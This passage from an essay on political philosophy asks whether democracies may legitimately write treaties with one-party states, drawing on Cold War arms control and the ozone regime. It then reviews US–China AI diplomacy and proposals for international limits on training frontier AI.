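- **Institutional integrity:** what it does must not differ grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

Finally, outsiders need enough information to check all this and to argue for changes.

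The Montreal Protocol does well by this standard. Democracies joined it and have kept approving amendments, and any member can leave at a year's notice. Phasing out CFCs violates nobody's basic rights, and an agreement without China would have left out a rapidly growing producer. Illegal production of CFC-11 was a serious lapse, but foreign scientists and campaigners could detect it and press Beijing to act. The standard can approve an agreement that a one-party state helped to write because it doesn't depend on who wrote the agreement. If a bad government writes bad rules, those rules should fail the three tests.

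A member's type of government can still matter when it defeats an institution's purpose. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which lost credibility because its members included notorious human rights abusers. Libya chaired the commission in 2003. A dictatorship that helps judge how other governments treat prisoners has an obvious reason to weaken the standard, but no comparable reason to want the ozone layer damaged.

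The Biological Weapons Convention does much worse, because one of its depositaries secretly broke it and outsiders had no reliable way to find out. But Buchanan and Keohane weigh their tests together, and they allow an institution to fall short if the alternative is bad enough. The alternative to the convention was no ban at all, so it probably keeps some legitimacy. It falls short mainly because it lacked inspectors, which the United States did not want either.

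Their theory has to be extended somewhat to cover arms treaties. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which issue rules and press states to obey them, and they distinguish these bodies from traditional treaties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes that a promise may be a better model than a ruler for treaties that bind only the states that join them. The INF Treaty fits the promise model well, because the United States exchanged promises with the Soviet Union and did not submit to its rule. People can have some obligation to keep a promise to someone they despise, particularly if that person is keeping their side of the bargain.

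Buchanan and Keohane also admit that the consent of democracies may do little for people elsewhere. They hope that campaign groups, researchers and journalists will speak up for everyone affected. But Moscow and Beijing suppressed many of the groups at home that could have done this. People near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, gained a lot when tests moved underground, but they had good reason to want the underground tests stopped too. They could not campaign openly for that until 1989, when a mass movement formed and helped to close the site. An agreement can therefore pass all three tests even if the people harmed by what it still allows have no way to complain.

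### Does an agreement have to be fair?

Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher of democracy, argues in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015) that international rules can get their authority from the agreement of states, provided the states are "highly representative" and negotiate fairly. He calls a way of making decisions legitimate if it gives people a duty to comply because of where a decision came from, whatever its content. In a democracy, that duty comes from everyone's equal say. He relies on states because no world body answers directly to ordinary people, and states are still by far the best means of holding power accountable to them on a large scale. Fair negotiation rules out force, fraud, and pressure from states with much more money or many more weapons.

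None of these treaties was negotiated by equals who all represented their people. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty as military equals, but the Soviet government did not represent its people. Many democracies joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the same two countries controlled the committee, the draft and the timetable. The 1990 London meeting on ozone came closer to fairness, because it gave developing countries half the seats on the fund's committee. But China, with about a fifth of the world's people, had no vote at the meeting, and its delegates answered to the Communist Party.

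Christiano accepts that his view counts against the present international system. *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Stefan Sciaraffa, suggests that the system "is not very legitimate though it may have some legitimacy". This is the closest position to an objection based on regime type that doesn't reject the treaties. On this view, both Soviet or Chinese authorship and American bullying weaken a rule's authority.

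It doesn't follow that a democracy may refuse to join. Christiano thinks that all states must pursue some aims together, such as peace and the avoidance of environmental disaster, and he cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states accept such aims. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, allows a state to turn down an agreement if it doubts in good faith that the plan will work, but it must then propose a feasible alternative. If its refusal would defeat the shared aim, other states may pressure it. In 1963 an American who objected to Soviet authorship of the test ban treaty would have needed another way to stop the fallout. No plan could have worked without the agreement of the Soviet Union, which less than two years earlier had conducted an open-air test of the largest bomb ever built.

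Christiano also doesn't see how Buchanan and Keohane's tests create a duty to follow a rule one thinks mistaken. The tests may show that an institution's rules are useful. But if the institution usually does good, he asks, why not obey it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong?

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that national officials may treat foreigners more justly by following a common rule, even one they think is wrong, than by relying on their own judgement, because they know little about people abroad and have strong reasons to favour their own voters. He borrows this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. Lefkowitz thinks Christiano "makes the perfect enemy of the good" by requiring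 equal say and fair bargaining before a rule can bind anyone.

Christiano replies with a story adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who hates the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because any replacement would run it better. To keep the job, he has to treat his orders as binding. He does more good by obeying than he would by using his own judgement, so Raz's test implies that the Nazis have authority over him, which is clearly false.

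Lefkowitz has a partial answer to this good counterexample. He holds that when obeying a rule helps us treat people justly, we owe our obedience to those people, not to whoever issued the rule. George's duty, if he has one, is to the people the weapons would have killed. The same distinction applies to the test ban. Radioactive strontium from fallout got into milk, and then into the bones of children who drank it. The United States owed it to those children to stop testing in the atmosphere, and that duty was no weaker because Nikita Khrushchev's diplomats had helped write the rule.

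Lefkowitz's argument works less well for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could argue that it understood the danger it faced from China better than the treaty's drafters did, and so had less reason than Canada to defer to them. Raz's test allows for this, since a rule may bind some states and not others. The argument is therefore more useful against the regime objection than against the power objection.

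Lefkowitz also helps explain why the test ban and the ozone treaty are easier to defend than a trade deal. Following Kant, he says that people must accept common rules if they cannot otherwise avoid wronging one another, but may choose whether to have them if they can keep apart. Countries can decline to trade, but they share one atmosphere, so a democracy is exposed to what a dictatorship releases into the air even if it refuses to make rules with it.

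### Would Rawls have tolerated the Soviet Union?

John Rawls, the most influential American political philosopher of the last century, thought that liberal societies should accept some undemocratic ones as equals. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, sorts societies into five kinds:

1. Liberal peoples.
2. Decent peoples, which are not liberal but are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members.
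3. Outlaw states, which refuse to follow reasonable international principles.
4. Societies whose poverty or history makes it hard for them to become liberal or decent.
5. Benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

Rawls starts from toleration at home. A liberal state does not require its citizens to hold liberal beliefs, only to live with others on fair terms. By analogy, he argues, liberal societies should not require every other society to be liberal. He imagines representatives of liberal peoples choosing principles for dealing with one another without knowing how large or powerful their own countries are. He argues that decent peoples would choose the same principles, which include keeping treaties. His example of a decent people is Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country where officials consult members of different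 groups, allow them to object and answer their objections seriously.

If the Soviet Union and China were decent peoples, their treaties with democracies would be a good example of this toleration. The table compares their conduct with Rawls's conditions.

| Condition | Soviet Union, 1963–1987 | China, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no aggressive aims | Failed: invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 | Doubtful: had invaded Vietnam in 1979 and kept up border fighting for years |
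| Respects basic human rights | Failed: jailed dissidents and locked some of them in psychiatric hospitals | Failed: soldiers had just killed protesters, and police could send people to labour camps without trial |
| Has officials who sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common idea of justice | Some officials were probably sincere | Some officials were probably sincere |
| Consults its members and answers dissent | Failed: citizens could send complaints to officials, but organised opposition was a crime | Failed, for much the same reason |

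Neither the Soviet Union nor China qualified. They weren't benevolent absolutisms either, because those respect human rights. The case for the Soviet Union is strongest after the INF Treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev freed more prisoners and withdrew from Afghanistan, but by then the country was becoming a different kind of state. China was less aggressive than the Soviet Union had been, but it treated its critics no better.

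So these treaties are not an example of the toleration Rawls defended. "The Law of Peoples" (1993), the essay that preceded his book of the same title, rules out accepting "tyrannical and dictatorial regimes" as members in good standing of a reasonable society of peoples. Anyone who cites the test ban to show that liberal principles require respect for one-party states misunderstands either Rawls's position or the nature of the Soviet regime.

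In the 1999 book, Rawls still accepts that liberal peoples may need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold outlaw states at bay, and he leaves it to experts to work out how. A treaty that limits both sides' missiles could be part of the answer, but it would be a different kind of agreement from one between peoples who respect each other.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes a "modus vivendi", or truce of convenience, from a principled order. His example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would be too damaging, and would abandon it if the balance of power changed. In a principled order, the parties keep the rules because they accept them as fair, so a party that grows stronger does not try to escape them. Rawls hoped that relations among liberal and decent peoples could be like this. The Canadian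 scholar Jean-François Thibault was sceptical. His *L'interprétation limitée du politique dans «The Law of Peoples» de John Rawls* opens by quoting Rawls's hope next to a warning from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe that denying political conflict does not make it disappear.

SALT I and the INF Treaty look like truces. The Soviet Union didn't keep even a truce under the Biological Weapons Convention, because it could cheat unseen. The test ban and the ozone rules are harder to classify, because we can seldom tell from behaviour alone why a government kept its word. The test ban survived the collapse of Soviet power, when the United States could have ignored it at little military risk, but by then Americans had no wish to test in the air. China accepted stricter ozone rules as it grew richer, which might show principle, but it also had factories making the substitutes.

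If a treaty is only a truce, the regime objection is weaker, because two armies can agree to stop shooting without either claiming a right to govern the other. The objection is stronger against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which two governments wrote for everyone else, and against votes under the ozone treaty that bind members who voted against them. In those cases it makes sense to ask what right some governments had to make rules for others.

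### What Rawls's liberal critics add

Many liberals thought Rawls was too generous to undemocratic societies. In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law* (1995), Tesón called the proposal in Rawls's earlier essay "too forgiving of serious forms of oppression in the name of liberal tolerance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rawls's decent peoples may deny some of their members free speech or equal treatment, and that his short list of human rights leaves out health and an adequate standard of living. It also describes the theory as parochial, because Rawls takes his standard of what is reasonable from liberal democratic culture.

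The first two criticisms are fair. A woman in Kazanistan could reasonably ask why foreign philosophers found her government good enough. And if even Kazanistan should not be a member in good standing, the Soviet Union certainly should not have been. But the criticisms don't count against the treaties in this history, because enemies can make a truce without either being a member in good standing.

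Buchanan (2000) argues in *Rawls's Law of Peoples* that Rawls's own method would produce quite different principles if it took account of the world economy and recognized that a state's population is often not a single people. The Soviet Union, for example, included Estonians, whose country it had annexed in 1940. It also included Ukraine and Byelorussia, which signed the test ban separately, although their voters had chosen neither their own governments nor the one in Moscow. Soviet diplomats who claimed to speak for "the Soviet people" were therefore claiming to speak for many who had never agreed to be part of it.

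Thomas Pogge puts the complaint in terms of respect. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he points out that only liberal and decent peoples have representatives when Rawls imagines the principles being chosen. The inhabitants of outlaw states and benevolent absolutisms have none. A Soviet dissident would thus have no voice at home or in Rawls's theory, in both cases because of the Communist Party.

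If these critics are right, excluding a one-party state from the drafting does not help the people that state silences, because nobody else there would speak for them. It would be better to write treaties that those people can use, as Soviet dissidents used the Helsinki agreement. An arms treaty could help them in a similar way on a smaller scale, for example by requiring inspection reports to be published where the country's citizens could read them.

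### When is a compromise rotten?

Many people care less about who had the right to sign an agreement than about whether it should have been signed at all. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that we should often accept an unjust compromise for the sake of peace, but that some compromises are wrong whatever they achieve. He calls a compromise rotten if it helps to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that systematically treats people with cruelty and humiliation.

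One of Margalit's examples is the American founders' bargain over slavery, which created a union by protecting the slaveholders' system. Another is the 1945 Yalta agreement to send Soviet citizens home from Western Europe, through which the Western allies directly helped Stalin's regime carry out its worst abuses. British and American soldiers forced many of these people onto trains and ships, and Stalin's police shot some and sent others to camps.

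Margalit allows some dealings with cruel regimes. He defends Winston Churchill's decision to side with Stalin against Hitler, because he thinks Hitler's regime attacked the idea that morality covers all human beings. He does not think Stalin's crimes, though enormous, amounted to such an attack.

Margalit thinks an agreement's author can sometimes matter more than its terms. He asks us to imagine that the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, had been demanded by Walther Rathenau, a liberal German foreign minister whom extremists had murdered in 1922. The demand might have been open to argument, since most people there were German. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was rotten chiefly because the other party was Hitler. This is a real objection to an author, and a better one than most of those senators raised against the Soviet Union. But it depends on how evil the regime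 was and has little to do with elections. Munich would still have been rotten if a majority of Germans had voted for Hitler, but not if the other party had been an unelected king with modest aims.

Did the arms treaties help to maintain a cruel regime? The Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev was less murderous than under Stalin, but it still ran labour camps for political prisoners, so the question is a fair one. There are three ways in which the treaties might have helped:

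- **Money:** limits on missiles could have saved the government money and so helped it to survive. By the CIA's estimates, though, Soviet military spending went on rising after SALT I.
- **Prestige:** the unearned standing that Soviet leaders got from summits probably helped them somewhat, though nobody can measure how much.
- **Silence:** a Western government that wanted a treaty might have gone easier on Soviet abuses. Some officials in the 1970s did want to, though President Reagan later pursued human rights and the INF Treaty together.

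None of this resembles the trains of 1945. If every indirect benefit made an agreement rotten, selling wheat to the Soviet Union would have been wrong, and Margalit's prohibition would be too broad for anyone to obey. The missile limits gave the KGB no new power over anyone. The ozone fund gave China money, a more direct benefit, but the money paid for refrigerator and foam factories to change their chemicals.

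If Moscow had asked for the return of defectors in exchange for giving up the SS-20, and Washington had agreed, the INF Treaty would have been immoral no matter how many missiles it eliminated. An AI agreement that gave a one-party state better tools for watching its citizens could be criticized for the same reason.

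## Who has objected to writing AI rules with China, and on what ground?

Politicians in London and Washington have objected to dealing with China over AI, mostly because they expect China to break its promises or misuse the technology. The most direct complaints about who writes AI rules come from Chinese officials, who object to rules that other countries make without them. The United States and China have not yet written a binding AI rule together. Between 2023 and 2026 they endorsed a declaration, co-sponsored UN resolutions and announced several understandings between their leaders, but none of these is a treaty and no legislature has approved any of them.

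### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Advanced AI could do serious harm, and governments should study the risks together (Bletchley Declaration) | Declaration by 28 countries and the European Union |
| March 2024 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | UN General Assembly resolution, led by the United States |
| July 2024 | Richer countries should help poorer ones to develop AI | UN General Assembly resolution, led by China |
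| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by leaders |
| May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Announcement by China, which an American minister had foreshadowed |
| September 2026 | The dialogue will continue, with a channel for AI incidents | Separate announcements by the two governments |
| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | American account of a meeting between leaders |

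Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration set no limits on AI and created no enforcement body. The two UN resolutions on AI, one American and one Chinese, were also only recommendations, and neither dealt with military uses. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on the sale of AI chips. The talks ended without a joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No legislature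 voted on their statement, but a month later the US Congress separately made human control American policy in the annual defence act.

Some news aggregators reported that President Trump and Xi signed an AI pact in Beijing in May 2026. The governments' documents don't support this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to AFP, this confirmed an earlier statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The reports of a pact may have come from the word "protocol".

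The next talks took place just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Chinese officials called them the first AI dialogue, apparently meaning the first in the new series, since they were part of the regular trade consultations. After the visit, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight points of consensus. One covers AI and includes a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next session in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House listed the same three things.

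The lists use different names for the technology. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's list kept the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence. In Xinhua's account of the leaders' next meeting, Trump talks about "super intelligence" while Xi talks about AI.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Public statements about the AI channel also do not identify who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The hotline's terms were more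 detailed. In June 1963 American and Soviet officials signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the teleprinters and the route of the cable. Nobody asked the Senate to approve that memorandum either, but anyone could read what the two sides had promised.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

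The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's report on the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or jointly written rules. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But the public evidence that he did comes from American officials, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In February 2026, both governments had declined to join a broader declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

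It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue session due in November took place. It was still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. A week earlier, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Xinhua report says the leaders discussed AI but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, so if officials did meet, Beijing didn't treat it as one of the summit's results.

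This makes objections to the AI talks harder to study than objections to the arms treaties. The American senators who opposed the INF Treaty had a text to criticise and had to explain their votes. A politician who dislikes the AI talks can only criticise a meeting or an invitation, and may not need to decide whether they object to China's government, its record or what the two sides might agree.

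### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain's decision to invite China to the 2023 summit caused the most open argument so far about China's part in AI rules. Shortly before the summit, Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, published a letter asking her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit, given its attitude to international law. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Some other Conservatives criticised the invitation.

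Truss's main argument was about trust. China's record of breaking its word would matter less if other governments could check what it was doing. Her point about state control is closer to an objection to the regime, since inspections could not resolve it. She could have meant that a government which uses AI to watch its citizens will want bad rules, which is an objection to terms nobody had yet written, or that such a government should not help write the rules at all. Her letter was about whom to invite, so she didn't have to say which she meant.

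Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda also endorsed the declaration, but the letter was about China. None of these three governments has a better claim than China's to represent its people through free elections, so someone who thought that only elected governments should make AI rules would have objected to all of them. China is much more powerful than the other three, and in 2023 Conservative MPs had particular reasons to be angry with it, including Chinese sanctions on some of them and an alleged spying case in Parliament.

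Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Western governments gave much the same reason for wanting China in the Montreal Protocol. But he left China out of a smaller group of governments and companies that agreed on the summit's second day to a plan for testing new models before release. The group included Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959. Sunak described the group as like-minded governments, by which he evidently didn't mean strictly elected democracies.

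### Vance, Trump and Congress

Vice President JD Vance sounded more hostile to China's form of government than Truss had. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, saying those regimes would try to "infiltrate, dig in, and seize" their information networks. China and about sixty other countries endorsed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

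Vance, who rejected the Paris statement that China had endorsed, objected to international AI rules because excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, a complaint he aimed mainly at Europeans. He warned about authoritarian regimes when he was talking about buying equipment from them, because he feared spying. Neither complaint was about China's endorsement of the statement. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. These are objections to the statement's terms, and Britain had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration with China only fifteen months before.

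The Trump administration has since kept the same two complaints apart. After Xi's visit in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In the words Stan quotes, he objects to international control of any kind, so he would presumably object just as much to an AI authority designed by Canada and Norway. His complaint doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds, but it is closest to a terms objection, because an agreement that left each government in charge of its own companies would resolve it.

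Trump's own doubts were about losing an advantage. In May he told Fox News, in an interview that Geopolitechs transcribes, that "it is a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. On the morning of his September summit with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Bessent, who had proposed an alert system to his Chinese counterparts that same week. Two months later Trump announced joint safety rules as a success. Someone who believed that the Chinese government had no right to help make the rules could hardly have changed position so quickly while that government stayed the same.

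Congress has had no US–China agreement on AI to vote on, so the best record of what its members think about China and AI concerns chips. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed, by a large bipartisan majority, a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Supporters argued that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military. A member could oppose chip sales for that reason and still want AI rules that bind both countries, as Senator Jackson wanted a tougher missile treaty.

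A concession on chips could still turn Congress against an AI agreement. According to Roytburg, looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If a president loosened them in exchange for Chinese promises about AI safety, members who distrust Beijing would have a strong objection to the terms, even without mentioning elections.

### Could democracies write the rules alone?

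Some people would rather China not help write AI rules at all. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already negotiated an AI treaty without China. Eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A country that did not help draft it can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

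The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to an AI treaty whose drafters had to be democracies, but the requirement is loose. Azerbaijan, which has had no competitive presidential election for decades, had a place in the negotiations as a member of the Council. The convention also leaves out national security, the part of AI policy where Western governments worry most about China. So it shows that a group made up mainly of democracies can agree on how to treat people at home, but it places no new duty on China.

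In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to its rivals. The coalition would then share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries had little choice but to accept its terms. Amodei feared that authoritarian governments would use the technology to dominate other countries and make their own rule permanent.

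Amodei cares more about the type of government than almost anyone in the Senate debates on arms control did. But he treats it mainly as a guide to what a government would do with power, so by the test used for the arms treaties, his case is closer to a trust objection. It also overlaps with Margalit's argument about rotten compromises. Neither argument requires him to think a Chinese signature is worthless, and he apparently doesn't. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily carry out the heavy testing that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI recommend, so their advice also suits their businesses.

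A person can consistently want democracies to lead in AI and also want an agreement with China. President Reagan built up American nuclear forces while negotiating the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union. The position becomes inconsistent only if the democracies expect China to accept limits it has no part in writing, since China could refuse.

### China's complaint about closed circles

China has made roughly that point since 2023. In October of that year, two weeks before Bletchley, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed drawing "ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister for science and technology, said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size.

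Beijing used almost the same words three years later. In November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had just signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw lines by ideology or form closed "small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Another Chinese news report describes the declaration as an agreement on AI supply chains.

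This is a power objection, because a role in writing the rules would remove it. It also counters the regime objection in advance. If governments can't be excluded over ideology, then being elected can't be a condition for helping to write the rules. A government that has never faced a contested national election has an obvious interest in that principle, but treaty law already follows it, and most UN members would probably defend it.

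China has been less consistent about small groups that include it. Officially, according to Geopolitechs, it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and rules based on broad consensus. Yet after the September summit Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that talks between China and the United States would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. China's state radio carried the comment in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), published by an official economic news site, expressed hope that the two countries would use the dialogue to help build global rules. In 1968, when China was not part of the talks, the People's Daily denounced two "nuclear overlords" for much the same kind of joint rule-making.

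Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and other writers argued before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was winning. They predicted that the American government would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the meeting, but didn't suggest that it lacked the authority to sign an agreement.

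### Countries outside the talks

If the United States and China write rules together, the strongest opposition may come from countries that had no part in the talks, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024 a UN advisory body reported that seven countries, all rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, belonged to none.

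In September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met, Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls and of any regime that favours a few top models over freely available ones. India made a similar argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

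Pakistan is an interested party, as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation as a way of sharing AI with the developing world. If China later agrees with the United States to restrict the most capable models, the organisation's members may find it awkward to protest, and China may find it awkward to ask them to comply. Bessent's stated aim of keeping such models from "non-state actors" would not by itself restrict any government. But a rule that actually kept models from criminals might have to limit who could publish them, which would affect companies and governments in other countries.

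Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models, also complained about concentrated power. He told the same Security Council meeting that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling the technology. His argument would also apply to an agreement between two democracies.

Diplomatic recognition has caused less trouble for AI talks than it did for the test ban. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, but it was not among the governments at Bletchley and it cannot vote at the UN. The American and Chinese leaders have discussed Taiwan and AI at the same meetings, apparently without connecting the two. They would have to connect them in a treaty to track chips from the factory, because much of the evidence would be in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise.

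### What does the public think?

Evidence on how Americans feel about AI rules shared with China is limited, and the most relevant study is old. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov, and they published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Respondents read background on competition between the United States and China in AI. Some also read one of three arguments, chosen at random: that the United States should stay ahead, that an arms race would be dangerous, or that the two peoples share a common humanity.

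Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were barely correlated, so many respondents evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and making rules with it. Only those who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment. The public in 2018 was therefore at least open to shared standards, and how the question was presented affected people's answers.

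This survey was taken more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and American opinion of China became much worse afterward. The statement about cooperation also didn't separate the reasons for disagreeing with it. Someone might have expected China to cheat, objected to giving up an advantage, or thought that a one-party state should have no say in American safety standards. The 1963 polls on the test ban have the same weakness.

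A fairly cheap survey could separate these reasons. Researchers would describe the same AI agreement to everyone, with the same limits and inspectors who could catch any violation. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read that the other country had an elected government, and the other half would read that a single party ruled it. The survey should not name the country, because "China" would also make people think of chips, Taiwan and other issues. If support was lower in the second group, even among people who believed the inspections would work, that would be direct evidence that people object to the regime itself.

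## How far does the treaty record carry over to AI?

People who cite the old treaties in arguments about AI might be trying to prove that democracies may write rules with a one-party state, that the public will accept such rules, or that the rules will work. A survey like the one just described would provide evidence only about public acceptance.

Whether joint rules are permissible is a moral question. Historical facts, such as how little the test ban burdened Soviet citizens, can inform the answer, but Senate votes cannot settle it. Evidence that people accept joint rules has to come from the polls, votes and stated reasons of people who knew who had written the rules and were free to reject them. To judge whether the rules work, we need to know what governments did after signing and what they would probably have done without the treaty. A treaty can be widely accepted and still fail, as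 when the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention without a dissenting vote while Moscow was building a secret weapons programme.

There is little evidence on whether the public would accept joint AI rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks it plausible that Americans and Britons would support limits on AI development, but notes that data from most other countries are sparse. People who want limits may also feel differently about limits that China helped to write. The past is a weak guide to whether such rules would work, because there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and finds this warning in some of them.

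### What recent proposals take from the treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the proposal closest to a finished treaty. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead, and would press every other country to join.

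The main rules limit training, the computation that produces a new AI model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building open to inspectors.

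Scher and colleagues offer precedents for every article, from the 1922 limits on warships to the INF Treaty's factory inspections. They warn that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work. They also cite a precedent for dealing with Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for its chips.

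Finke assumes a smaller membership, the NATO countries and China, and asks how a limit on training should end. None of the older agreements Finke surveys, including the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. The AI limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could leave at four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large data centre.

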